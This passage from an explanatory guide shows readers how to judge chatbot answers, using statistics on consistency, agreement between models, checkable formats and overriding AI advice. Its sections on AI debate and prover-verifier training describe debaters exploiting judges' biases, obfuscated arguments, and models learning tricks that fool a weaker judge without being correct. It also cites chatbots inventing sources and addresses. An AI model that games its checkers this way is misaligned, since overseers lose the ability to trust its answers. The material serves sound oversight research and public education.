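| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement hardly changed the odds that an answer was right, because the model reached that level of agreement on 77% of the questions, including many that it got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 reached it on 88%. The Claude results come from only 48 questions with ten attempts each, and newer models may behave differently, but in general, the more consistent a model is, the less its agreement helps people judge whether an answer is right.

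Changing the form of a question may reveal more than repeating it word for word. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer under every order on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Some of their apparent certainty was a preference for certain positions in the list. If Ben gives a chatbot three options to choose from, he could ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed.

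Asking a model to doubt itself seems to achieve little. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which all eight of a system's first answers agreed. On the hardest test, 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the system to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with evidence against its answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

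If a chatbot changes its answer when shown counter-evidence, that is a strong sign that the original was wrong, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it was right. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of those and 4% of the right ones. The chance that the original answer was wrong then rises from 20% to 56% if the answer changes, and falls only to 17% if it doesn't. The strength of the warning also depends on the model, since the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed as many as 28.3% of its right answers.

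Asking a model the same question several times can also help when its errors are mostly of one kind. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions of patients, ten times each, with emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care as the possible answers. The best model was right 78% of the time. Taking the least urgent of the repeated answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, which makes sense if the models were usually too cautious.

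That rule is a bad one for Anna. If a chatbot recognises a brain bleed in 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, all ten answers will be "emergency" only about 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, following the least urgent answer would send her to bed or to an ordinary appointment. Real attempts are not independent, so she would probably be misdirected in fewer than 40% of cases, but the rule would still be dangerous. In the 4 points, an unnecessary trip to hospital counts the same as a missed bleed.

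### Asking a second model

A second model made by a different company looks more like a true second opinion. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often the two are wrong together. Take two models that are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions:

| | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 64 | 32 | 4 | 94% |
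| Wrong together on 12 questions | 72 | 16 | 12 | 86% |
| Wrong on the same 20 questions | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

The 94% and the 80% are the same as for Anna's second adviser earlier: 94% if the second adviser's errors were independent of the first's, and 80% if the second repeated the first. If the two models are both wrong on 12 questions, each is wrong alone on 8. They then agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of those, or 86%.

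Disagreement from the second model is also a sign that the first may be wrong. When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes/no question, each is right half the time, so the chance that the first model's answer is right falls from 80% to 50%. If their errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 16 of the first model's 20 mistakes. In the middle row, it disagrees with only 8.

The middle row is for an error correlation of 0.5, which is close to what researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the study's measure, the three models together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If two models are each right 92% of the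 time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the answers they agree on are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

Switching companies did not help much either. The correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's own models. Between leading models and small open models, it was only 0.07, which makes a small model's agreement surprisingly valuable. If the small model is right about two thirds of the time, as the small models in this study were, its agreement with a leading model would also bring the chance that the answer is right to about 95%. But it would disagree on about a third of the questions, and the leading model would be right in 87% of those disagreements, so Ben would get a lot of false alarms.

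Picking the better of two responses is different from advising a tenant, so the correlation may not be the same for Ben's questions. But studies of ordinary test questions also find many shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

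With four options, agreement should be stronger evidence than on a yes/no question, because two wrong models can pick different wrong answers. In the middle row, both models are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree on a wrong answer only 4 times, and their agreed answers would be right 95% of the time. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, their agreed answers would be right 91% of the time. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, agreed answers would be right about 87% of the time, almost the same as for a yes/no question.

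A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and about 75% for the average one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting among models does not help. That holds for someone who knows which model is best for their kind of question and can use it, but anyone else can still gain from a vote, because the vote did much better than a model picked at random.

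Models often go wrong together because they make the same assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which all four models in the panel agreed but were marked wrong. Two were marking errors. In the rest, the models had relied on the same convention or rule of thumb. On one problem, for example, they all gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Something similar could happen to Ben if he lives in Scotland and doesn't say so, since every chatbot he asks may assume that English law applies. Asking each one what it has assumed about his case is more likely to expose the mistake than asking another chatbot.

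### Asking strangers

Some people ask other people about the AI's answer. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 first-hand accounts from Reddit of people using AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the advice independently, for example against an official source or with a professional. In 9.8% of cases, people had compared several models, and one person described making them argue with each other. In 19.6%, people posted the AI's advice and asked the forum about it while they could still change course. These figures are minimums, because others may have checked without saying so.

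People who reported outcomes described about 20 good ones for every bad one. This ratio is weak evidence of the advice's quality, because people who lost may not have wanted to post, and an official-looking letter can work even when its legal claims are wrong. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving such a letter. Among the failures, a user nearly failed to serve papers on an opponent because the AI had invented the court's address, and a lawyer found that 9 of 10 cases cited in a draft did not exist. A second model might have caught the wrong address, but checking the court's website would have been conclusive.

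The kind of reply people got depended on where they posted. The researchers sorted the replies with an AI model, whose labels matched those of legal experts fairly well on a sample.

| Type of reply | Legal forums | Technology forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed the substance | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Off the subject | 9.7% | 33.0% |
| Sceptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |

Around 95% of the replies were in the technology forums, where support was more common than scepticism. A tenant who posts there could collect dozens of encouraging comments from people who have not considered the law, and a few replies in a legal forum are probably more useful.

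Owens and colleagues did not test whether the replies were correct, so we don't know how much a forum's approval should raise Ben's confidence. People who know housing law may well make different mistakes from a chatbot, which would make their agreement more valuable than another model's. That advantage is lost if they paste his question into the same chatbot, or if they read its polished answer first and approve it without working through the question themselves. Ben would do better to post the facts and his question first, and show the AI's answer only after he has some replies. He should also leave out names and addresses, since his landlord can read the forum.

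## Asking for answers that are cheap to check

Confidence and agreement are clues about an answer as a whole. Anna and Ben can also ask for the answer in a format that lets them test part of it, even if they cannot judge the rest. But some tests take more time than they save.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when it costs less than

the chance that the answer is wrong × the chance that the check catches the error × the loss avoided by catching it.

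Suppose Ben asks a chatbot where to send a complaint, and sending it to the wrong place would mean 200 minutes of phone calls and rewriting. If such answers are wrong 10% of the time and a check catches 60% of the errors, the check saves him 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes less than 12 minutes.

He avoids the whole 200 minutes only if he finds the right address after discovering the error. If his second attempt is right 70% of the time, the check saves 8.4 minutes instead of 12.

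Checks can also reject right answers. Suppose this one rejects 5% of them, and each false alarm keeps Ben on hold to an advice line for 40 minutes. That adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 minutes to the average time he spends, so the limit falls from 12 minutes to 10.2. False alarms are far more harmful if Ben drops the answer without a second look. If dropping a right answer also loses him 200 minutes, a check that rejects 6.7% of right answers saves no time, however quick it is, because half of its alarms are false.

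A second check is worth less time than the first. An answer that has passed the first check has about a 4% chance of being wrong (ignoring false alarms), so another check that catches 60% of the remaining errors is worth only about 5 minutes. If it looks for the same thing as the first, it is worth no time at all. Checks are also worth less time as chatbots become more accurate. At an error rate of 2%, the limit for the first check falls to 2.4 minutes.

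The answer format affects both the cost of a check and the share of errors it catches.

| Format | What the reader checks | What the reader must still trust | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted passage with a link | The page exists and contains those words | The page is right, current and about the reader's situation | Rules, deadlines, prices |
| Result to try out | It works on cases with a known outcome | It works on the other cases too | Sums, software, repairs |
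| Separate steps | The steps the reader can judge | The other steps, and that none is missing | Bills, budgets, entitlements |
| Debate between two models | Which side leaves objections unanswered | The side that argues better is right | Disputes that come down to a fact the reader can look up |
| Answer from a model trained to satisfy a weaker checker | Whether the reasoning is easy to follow and holds up | Errors that fool people would not have fooled the checker | Subjects with known answers to train on, mainly mathematics |
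| Machine-checked proof | What the formal statement means | The checking software | Mathematics, some properties of software |

### Quoted passages with links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and links affect people who don't know the answer. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The first two columns of figures show how often people's own final answers were right. The last column shows a calculation of how often they would be right if the AI were right 90% of the time and they reacted to it in the same way.

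| Format of the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | With an AI that is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the AI was right and gave no links, adding an explanation reduced the share who said they would ask one from 71% to 28%.

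Links alone gave the best protection against wrong answers. But by the same calculation, links with an explanation do better overall once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would be right more often than the people in any of the four rows. Rejecting right answers as often as these people did would lower accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points, while catching every wrong answer would raise it by only 10.

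Most of the 308 people (189) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a link in 26% of the cases where they had one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Opening links was associated with spending about one extra minute per question.

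With an AI that is right 90% of the time, these differences amount to a gain of about 7.5 percentage points. By the checking rule, opening a link is therefore worth the minute it takes if a wrong answer would waste more than about 14 minutes. The true gain may be smaller, because people who open links may also be more careful in other ways.

The links in the trial were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. They cite earlier work which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements their sources did not support, and that ChatGPT invented medical sources. These findings are from 2024 or before, when few chatbots searched the web well, so they are a better guide to how chatbots fail than to how often they fail today. The housing charity could measure the current rate for its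 own tenants' questions. A volunteer with no legal training can check whether a quoted sentence appears on the linked page, and at two minutes each, checking 100 quotations would take less than half a day.

The rate determines how much a successful check proves. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that Ben finds the quoted sentence, saying what the chatbot claims, for 90% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones (invented figures). Finding it raises the chance that the answer is right to 94%, and not finding it lowers the chance to 35%. A missing quotation is therefore a strong warning, and an invented court case would fail this check at once.

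The 25% covers wrong answers with genuine quotations. The quoted page may describe the law in another country or the rules before a recent change, or the next paragraph may contain an exception. Ben can catch some of these errors by reading the date, the heading and the paragraphs on either side of the quotation.

A link to a forty-page document is not a cheap check. Ben should ask for the exact sentence, so that he can find it with his browser's search function:

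> Quote the sentence from an official page that answers this, with a link. If you can't find one, tell me so.

Organisations have their own reasons to make AI answers easy to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was on another page of the airline's website. A tribunal held the airline responsible. If the chatbot had quoted that page, the customer could have caught the error in seconds.

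### Results that can be tried out

Ben owes £2,400 on a credit card that charges 1.5% a month, and wants to clear the debt in a year. A chatbot tells him to pay £220.03 a month. He doesn't know the formula, but he can enter £2,400 at the top of a spreadsheet, then add 1.5% and subtract £220.03 on each of the next twelve rows. The last row is within a few pence of zero. If the chatbot had said £236 (a twelfth of the debt plus the first month's interest), the last row would show an overpayment of £208.

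This takes about five minutes and catches any error in the arithmetic. It can't catch a wrong interest rate or a missing fee, so Ben has to check the rate and fees against his card statement.

Someone who can't program can test a program in much the same way. Suppose a chatbot writes a script to rename 2,000 holiday photos by date. The user can run it on copies of 20 photos and check the results. By the rule for clean audits, success on 20 randomly chosen photos is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, so it is better to include awkward cases on purpose, such as a photo with no date or two taken in the same second.

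Programmers automate this with tests, short programs that compare a result with the expected one. A chatbot can write both the script and the tests, but if it misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake. At least some of the expected results should come from the user, who knows what the photos should be called.

Trying something out is a useful check only if failure would do little harm. If the script goes wrong on copies, the originals are unaffected. But Anna can't safely test the advice to go to bed by following it, because she could come to harm if it's wrong.

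### Answers in separate steps

An explanation helps with checking only if the reader can judge some of what it contains. Suppose the chatbot tells Ben that he owes £180 for the carpet, and gives five steps:

1. The carpet cost £600 new.
2. It was seven years old when he left.
3. A carpet of this kind lasts ten years.
4. The damage goes beyond ordinary wear.
5. Three tenths of £600 is £180.

Ben can check the price against the landlord's receipt, the age against the inventory, and the arithmetic in his head. He can ask for a quoted source for the ten years. The fourth step is a judgement, so he can take that part of the legal question, with photographs, to an advice line, where someone can answer it in a few minutes.

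If each step is right 96% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right 82% of the time. If someone checks the three easy steps perfectly, the chance that the other two are right is 92%. This assumes that the list is complete. If the chatbot has left out the deadline by which the landlord must claim, checking every step on the list will not reveal the omission.

For this kind of check, Ben needs to know only whether the steps are true and lead to the conclusion. They don't have to describe how the model actually reached its answer. Kim and colleagues stress that a user has no reliable way to find that out.

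Even a reader who can't judge any single step can look for steps that contradict each other. In the same trial, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People reached the right answer 30% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 17% of the time when it was consistent. About 70% still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction is a good sign that an answer is wrong, but three examples are too few to tell how reliable it is.

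Step-by-step reasoning is more useful to readers who know the subject. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. But a radiologist can also compare a phrase like "numerous masses in the liver" with the scan, while to Anna it would just sound expert.

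### Warnings and hidden answers

Some designers try to make people check advice more without making it easier to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such designs on 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

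Under the advice, one group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third received an *implicit answer*, advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out the last step. A control group got ordinary advice.

On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always taken the advice when it was right and otherwise kept their own answer. All three designs reduced overreliance, but highlighting and implicit answers also tended to make people reject good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the jars.

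A made-up example shows why reducing overreliance isn't enough. Ben disagreed with the AI in 44 cases, of which the AI was right in 32 and he was right in 12. If he follows the AI in 60% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, he gets about 26 of the 44 right. A design that cuts these shares to 45% and 30% reduces his overreliance by a quarter, but he then gets only about 23 right, because he follows the AI less often without getting better at recognising when it is right.

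Each design has a plausible weakness. Highlighting marks words to which the model gave a low probability, but the model may give a low probability to a word with an equally good synonym and a high probability to a wrong date. Implicit answers took people much longer to use, and on the jars they may have led some people to keep their own estimate instead of doing the sum. The disclaimer took no extra effort and worked best, but Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see under every answer.

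That caution fits the wider evidence. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students accepted a diagnosis from ChatGPT as readily with a "can make mistakes" notice as without it. Features that make checking easier, such as sources, helped more reliably, although the review's evidence for this includes the trial by Kim and colleagues. Specific warnings also look promising. In one study with three kinds of task, telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors. A charity that knows its chatbot is weak on deposits should therefore say so when tenants ask about them, and link to the relevant rules.

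### Debate before a lay judge

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who doesn't know the subject could still pick the right side by seeing which model makes claims the other can't refute.

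Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

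So debate helped people abandon mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. In another part of the study, five commercial models served as judges and chose the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. A person who copied any of these models' answers would have done far better than one who read both sides of a debate.

The comparison is unfair to debate in one respect. Copying works only if the model is trying to give the right answer, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. Debate is still a poor way for Ben, who is asking an ordinary chatbot about a carpet, to decide whom to believe.

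When the researchers combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. The most confident judges, about 28% of the total, were right 75% of the time.

That last result may not hold if a debater is dishonest. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates designed to exploit particular biases in the judges. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and knowing the bias by name did not help them resist it. The result was better in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Lay judges' accuracy evidently depends a lot on the claims and the debaters.

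Using another AI as the judge isn't a safe solution either. After reading the debates on science and technology, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Other work that Carro and colleagues review suggests that debate helps when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot, and when they are better than the judge at recognising right answers. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges often did just as well by answering directly.

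Debate can also help by pointing the reader to something they can check. Suppose one model argues that clause 9 of the tenancy agreement makes Ben responsible for the carpet, and the other replies that clause 9 is about pets. Ben can read clause 9 himself instead of judging which argument is more convincing.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also try to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In *prover-verifier training*, one model, the prover, writes solutions to problems whose answers the developer knows. A weaker model, the verifier, reads each solution and judges whether it is right. The developer rewards the prover for right solutions that the verifier accepts. In some versions, the developer also rewards a prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and trains the verifier on these until it rejects them. Over many rounds, the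 prover rewarded for right solutions should learn to write out its reasoning in steps that a less capable reader can follow.

This method differs from rewarding whatever human raters like, which can teach a model to be persuasive when it is wrong. The developer knows the right answer, so a wrong solution never counts as a success for the honest prover. Because the method needs known answers, it suits mathematics, where right answers are plentiful and definite, much better than advice about a pension or a headache.

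A weak checker can still have blind spots that a prover learns to exploit. Carro and colleagues describe 2026 work on a related method, in which developers trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems went up, but the debaters also learned tricks that persuaded the judge without making their answers correct. Even a verifier without such blind spots is a stand-in for human readers, who may have trouble with different things.

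Ben can't train a model, but he can ask for short steps without jargon, which may make an answer easier to follow. This doesn't protect him from readable but wrong answers the way the training did, because in training those answers had to get past a checker that was looking for errors.

### A proof that software has checked

A machine-checked proof requires the least work from its reader. The author writes the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions. The program rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however fluent the writing or reputable the author.

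In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model used this format to disprove a famous conjecture, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It held that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must match the ordinary one smoothly. Mathematicians had known since 1982 that such spaces match it continuously, which roughly means that you can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing. A smooth match must also avoid creases in both directions. The model found a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly.

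OpenAI published six papers that few people can follow, along with a proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical claims, scanned almost 328,000 lines of Lean code in the release. Because Lean checks the proof, nobody has to read it to know that it is valid.

Someone does have to read the claim, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. For example, Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, noticed that a formal problem in an OpenAI blog post had the letter *f* where it needed *g*, so a condition meant for one function applied to another. Lean can correctly check a proof of such a statement, but the proof still won't answer the original question. If the slip makes the conditions contradict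 each other, anything follows from them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns users that establishing whether a proof proves what they claim is harder than it seems.

For the Poincaré result, checking what the theorem states is a small part of the job. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), the theorem is the negation of a statement adapted from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. That statement concerns every smooth four-dimensional space of the right overall shape, with no hidden extra conditions in the main file. A specialist can compare it with the textbook version in a tiny fraction of the time needed to follow the proof, though the comparison has to include the definitions it uses.

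The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. The tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted assumptions, and passes the chosen checkers. The reader must still trust that the logic is sound and that no bug affects all of the checkers, but these requirements are the same for every theorem, and many people have reason to look for such faults.

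A machine check covers only the theorem it was run on. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers contain results outside the Lean theorem, such as the existence of infinitely many of these unusual spheres. A reader depends on the mathematicians who study the papers to check those results.

The papers also give a second proof of the main result, but Lean has checked only the other one. The mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop the method behind the unchecked proof, and would still like a machine to check it. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that the proof is unchecked, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invites readers to have their AIs help turn it into Lean.

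Anna and Ben can't use this format for their questions. No set of definitions can settle whether Anna needs to go to hospital. A checker could confirm that Ben owes £180 if the carpet cost £600, lasts ten years and was seven years old, but his difficulty is knowing whether those premises are right.

### When checking is as hard as producing

Most of these formats rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding two numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only a minute. Debate and prover-verifier training both depend on the hope that something similar is true of arguments.

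Claims that something does not exist are often hard to check. If the chatbot tells Ben that clause 14 forbids the landlord's charge, he can read clause 14. But if it tells him that nothing in the agreement allows the charge, he has to read the whole agreement, as he would have done without the chatbot. Similarly, a single reliable page can confirm that two drugs interact, but the reliability of a claim that they are safe together depends on how thorough the search for interactions was.

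Sometimes a clever argument gets round this. There are infinitely many possible smooth matches between the new four-dimensional space and the sphere, so nobody could rule them out one by one. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, so if it differs, no match exists. Everyday questions rarely have such a proof, but Ben can partly check the answer he gets. He can ask for every clause that mentions carpets, flooring, cleaning or damage, then search the agreement for those words himself. If he finds a clause that the chatbot left out, he knows that its list was incomplete.

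Long arguments are also hard to check, because any step could contain an error, and checking a hundred steps may take longer than asking someone who already knows the answer. Research on debate has found a similar problem with *obfuscated arguments*, which are so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't point to the flaw. Predictions are even harder to check. Checking a forecast of the pension Ben will have in thirty years, for example, means making the forecast again.

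Checking can also be easy for one person and impossible for another. Radiologists could compare the AI's reasoning with the scans, for example, but other people could not. A format that helps a lawyer check an answer may not help Ben. The charity should therefore test its answer formats on tenants by planting errors and counting how many the tenants catch.

Checking an answer can be worthwhile even when it is no easier than producing one. The checking rule is to weigh the time and effort a check takes against the loss it avoids. If Ben stands to lose a £1,000 deposit, an hour with the tenancy agreement may be worthwhile, even if he could have worked out the answer himself in that hour and so saved no time by asking.

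A quick check is useful to Anna for only one of the two answers she might get. If the chatbot tells her to stay at home, she can take a minute to compare her symptoms with a health service's list of headaches that need urgent care. If the list includes a sudden, severe headache like hers, she has caught a dangerous error. If nothing matches, she has learned much less, because the list may be incomplete or describe her symptom in words she doesn't recognise. If the chatbot tells her to go, she should leave without checking the list, because failing to find her symptom there would not be a good reason to stay.

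## Deciding whether to follow or override

Suppose Ben has asked a clear question and checked what he can, and he still doubts the chatbot's answer. Even if the chatbot is more accurate than he is, he might do better by sometimes overriding it than by always following it, but that depends on how well he can tell when it is wrong.

### How selective an override has to be

In the example of Ben's yes/no questions, he is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44 questions in 100, and the AI is wrong on 12 of those and right on 32. If Ben keeps his own answer on a share *w* of the 12 and a share *r* of the 32, he gets 80 + 12*w* − 32*r* questions right. He would get 80 by always following the AI, so overriding it improves his score only if *w*/*r* is greater than 32/12, which means that when they disagree, he must be more than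 about 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

If he overrides 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, he can tell them apart to some extent, but his ratio is only 1.5 and he ends up with 74 right. If he overrides 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, his ratio is 4 and he ends up with 82 right.

With independent errors, the ratio he needs is the AI's odds of being right divided by his own:

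[*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h*/(1 − *h*)].

The table applies this to Ben, whose own accuracy stays at 60%.

| AI's accuracy | AI wrong, Ben right | AI right, Ben wrong | Override ratio needed | Score if he overrides perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 18 | 28 | 1.6 | 88 |
| 80% | 12 | 32 | 2.7 | 92 |
| 90% | 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 96 |
| 95% | 3 | 38 | 12.7 | 98 |

As the AI improves, Ben needs to be much better at telling when it is wrong, and he gains less from doing so. Shared mistakes further raise the ratio he needs. If he and the 80% AI are both wrong on 16 questions instead of 8, he can correct it on only 4 questions and can replace a right answer with a wrong one on 24, so he needs a ratio of 6.

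Ben can't observe his ratio directly, but he can count his overrides. An override can only be right if the AI was wrong. So if the AI is right 95% of the time, at most 5 overrides in 100 questions can be right, and anyone who makes more than 10 will get more questions wrong than if they had always followed the AI.

Ben can also use the ratio to judge a hunch. Suppose that when he and the AI disagree, he feels uneasy about half of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones. His unease is then evidence that the AI is wrong, with a ratio of 2. That would justify overriding an AI that is right 70% of the time, but not one that is right 80%.

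### Why the surer side should not simply win

A tempting rule is to go with whichever of the two is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can backfire even if both are perfectly calibrated. An invented set of 100 questions shows how:

| Questions | Ben's answer | AI's answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
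| 72 | Yes, 90% sure | Yes, 90% sure | Yes |
| 8 | Yes, 90% sure | No, 80% sure | No |
| 8 | No, 80% sure | Yes, 90% sure | No |
| 12 | No, 80% sure | No, 80% sure | No on 8, yes on 4 |

Ben and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Ben is 90% sure on 80 of them and gets 72 of those right, and he is 80% sure on the other 20 and gets 16 right. The AI has the same record, so each gets 88 right. Someone who always sides with the surer one gets only 80 right, because the less sure one is right in all 16 disagreements. Siding with the less sure one would give 96, but Ben could learn that only from a record of past disagreements.

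The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the advisers' stated probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging them and taking a vote. Any such rule that never does worse than the less accurate adviser must follow the same adviser practically every time. Someone who knows that an adviser is calibrated still doesn't know how often it is right on the questions where the other one disagrees.

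Combining two opinions can still work, but nobody can guarantee that it will from the confidence levels alone. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods rely either on independent errors or on data about how the advisers perform together. The one exception they find is complete certainty, and 95% confidence isn't enough. If a calibrated adviser is 100% sure, it is right whatever the other one thinks, so one party can safely make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

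Most people are sometimes wrong when they feel certain. Still, Ben knows some things, such as whether he owns a dog, about as surely as anyone can know anything.

### How often clinicians managed it

According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps any answer they both gave, the two together beat the AI alone exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. The override ratio gives the same condition.

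They then looked at seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and made a final decision. The published counts are enough to calculate how often the clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and what ratio they needed.

| Task | More accurate alone | Kept own answer when it was right | Kept own answer when it was wrong | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
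| Knee scans | AI | 91% | 84% | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Heart traces | AI | 86% | 59% | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | AI | 85% | 63% | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | AI | 85% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians | 90% | 19% | 4.70 | 0.94 |
| Ulcerative colitis | Clinicians | 78% | 66% | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Colorectal growths | Clinicians | 64% | 23% | 2.74 | 0.72 |

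In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than clinicians working alone, the clinicians' final decisions with AI advice were less accurate than the AI's answers. In the three studies where the clinicians were better, their decisions with AI advice were more accurate than either alone. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

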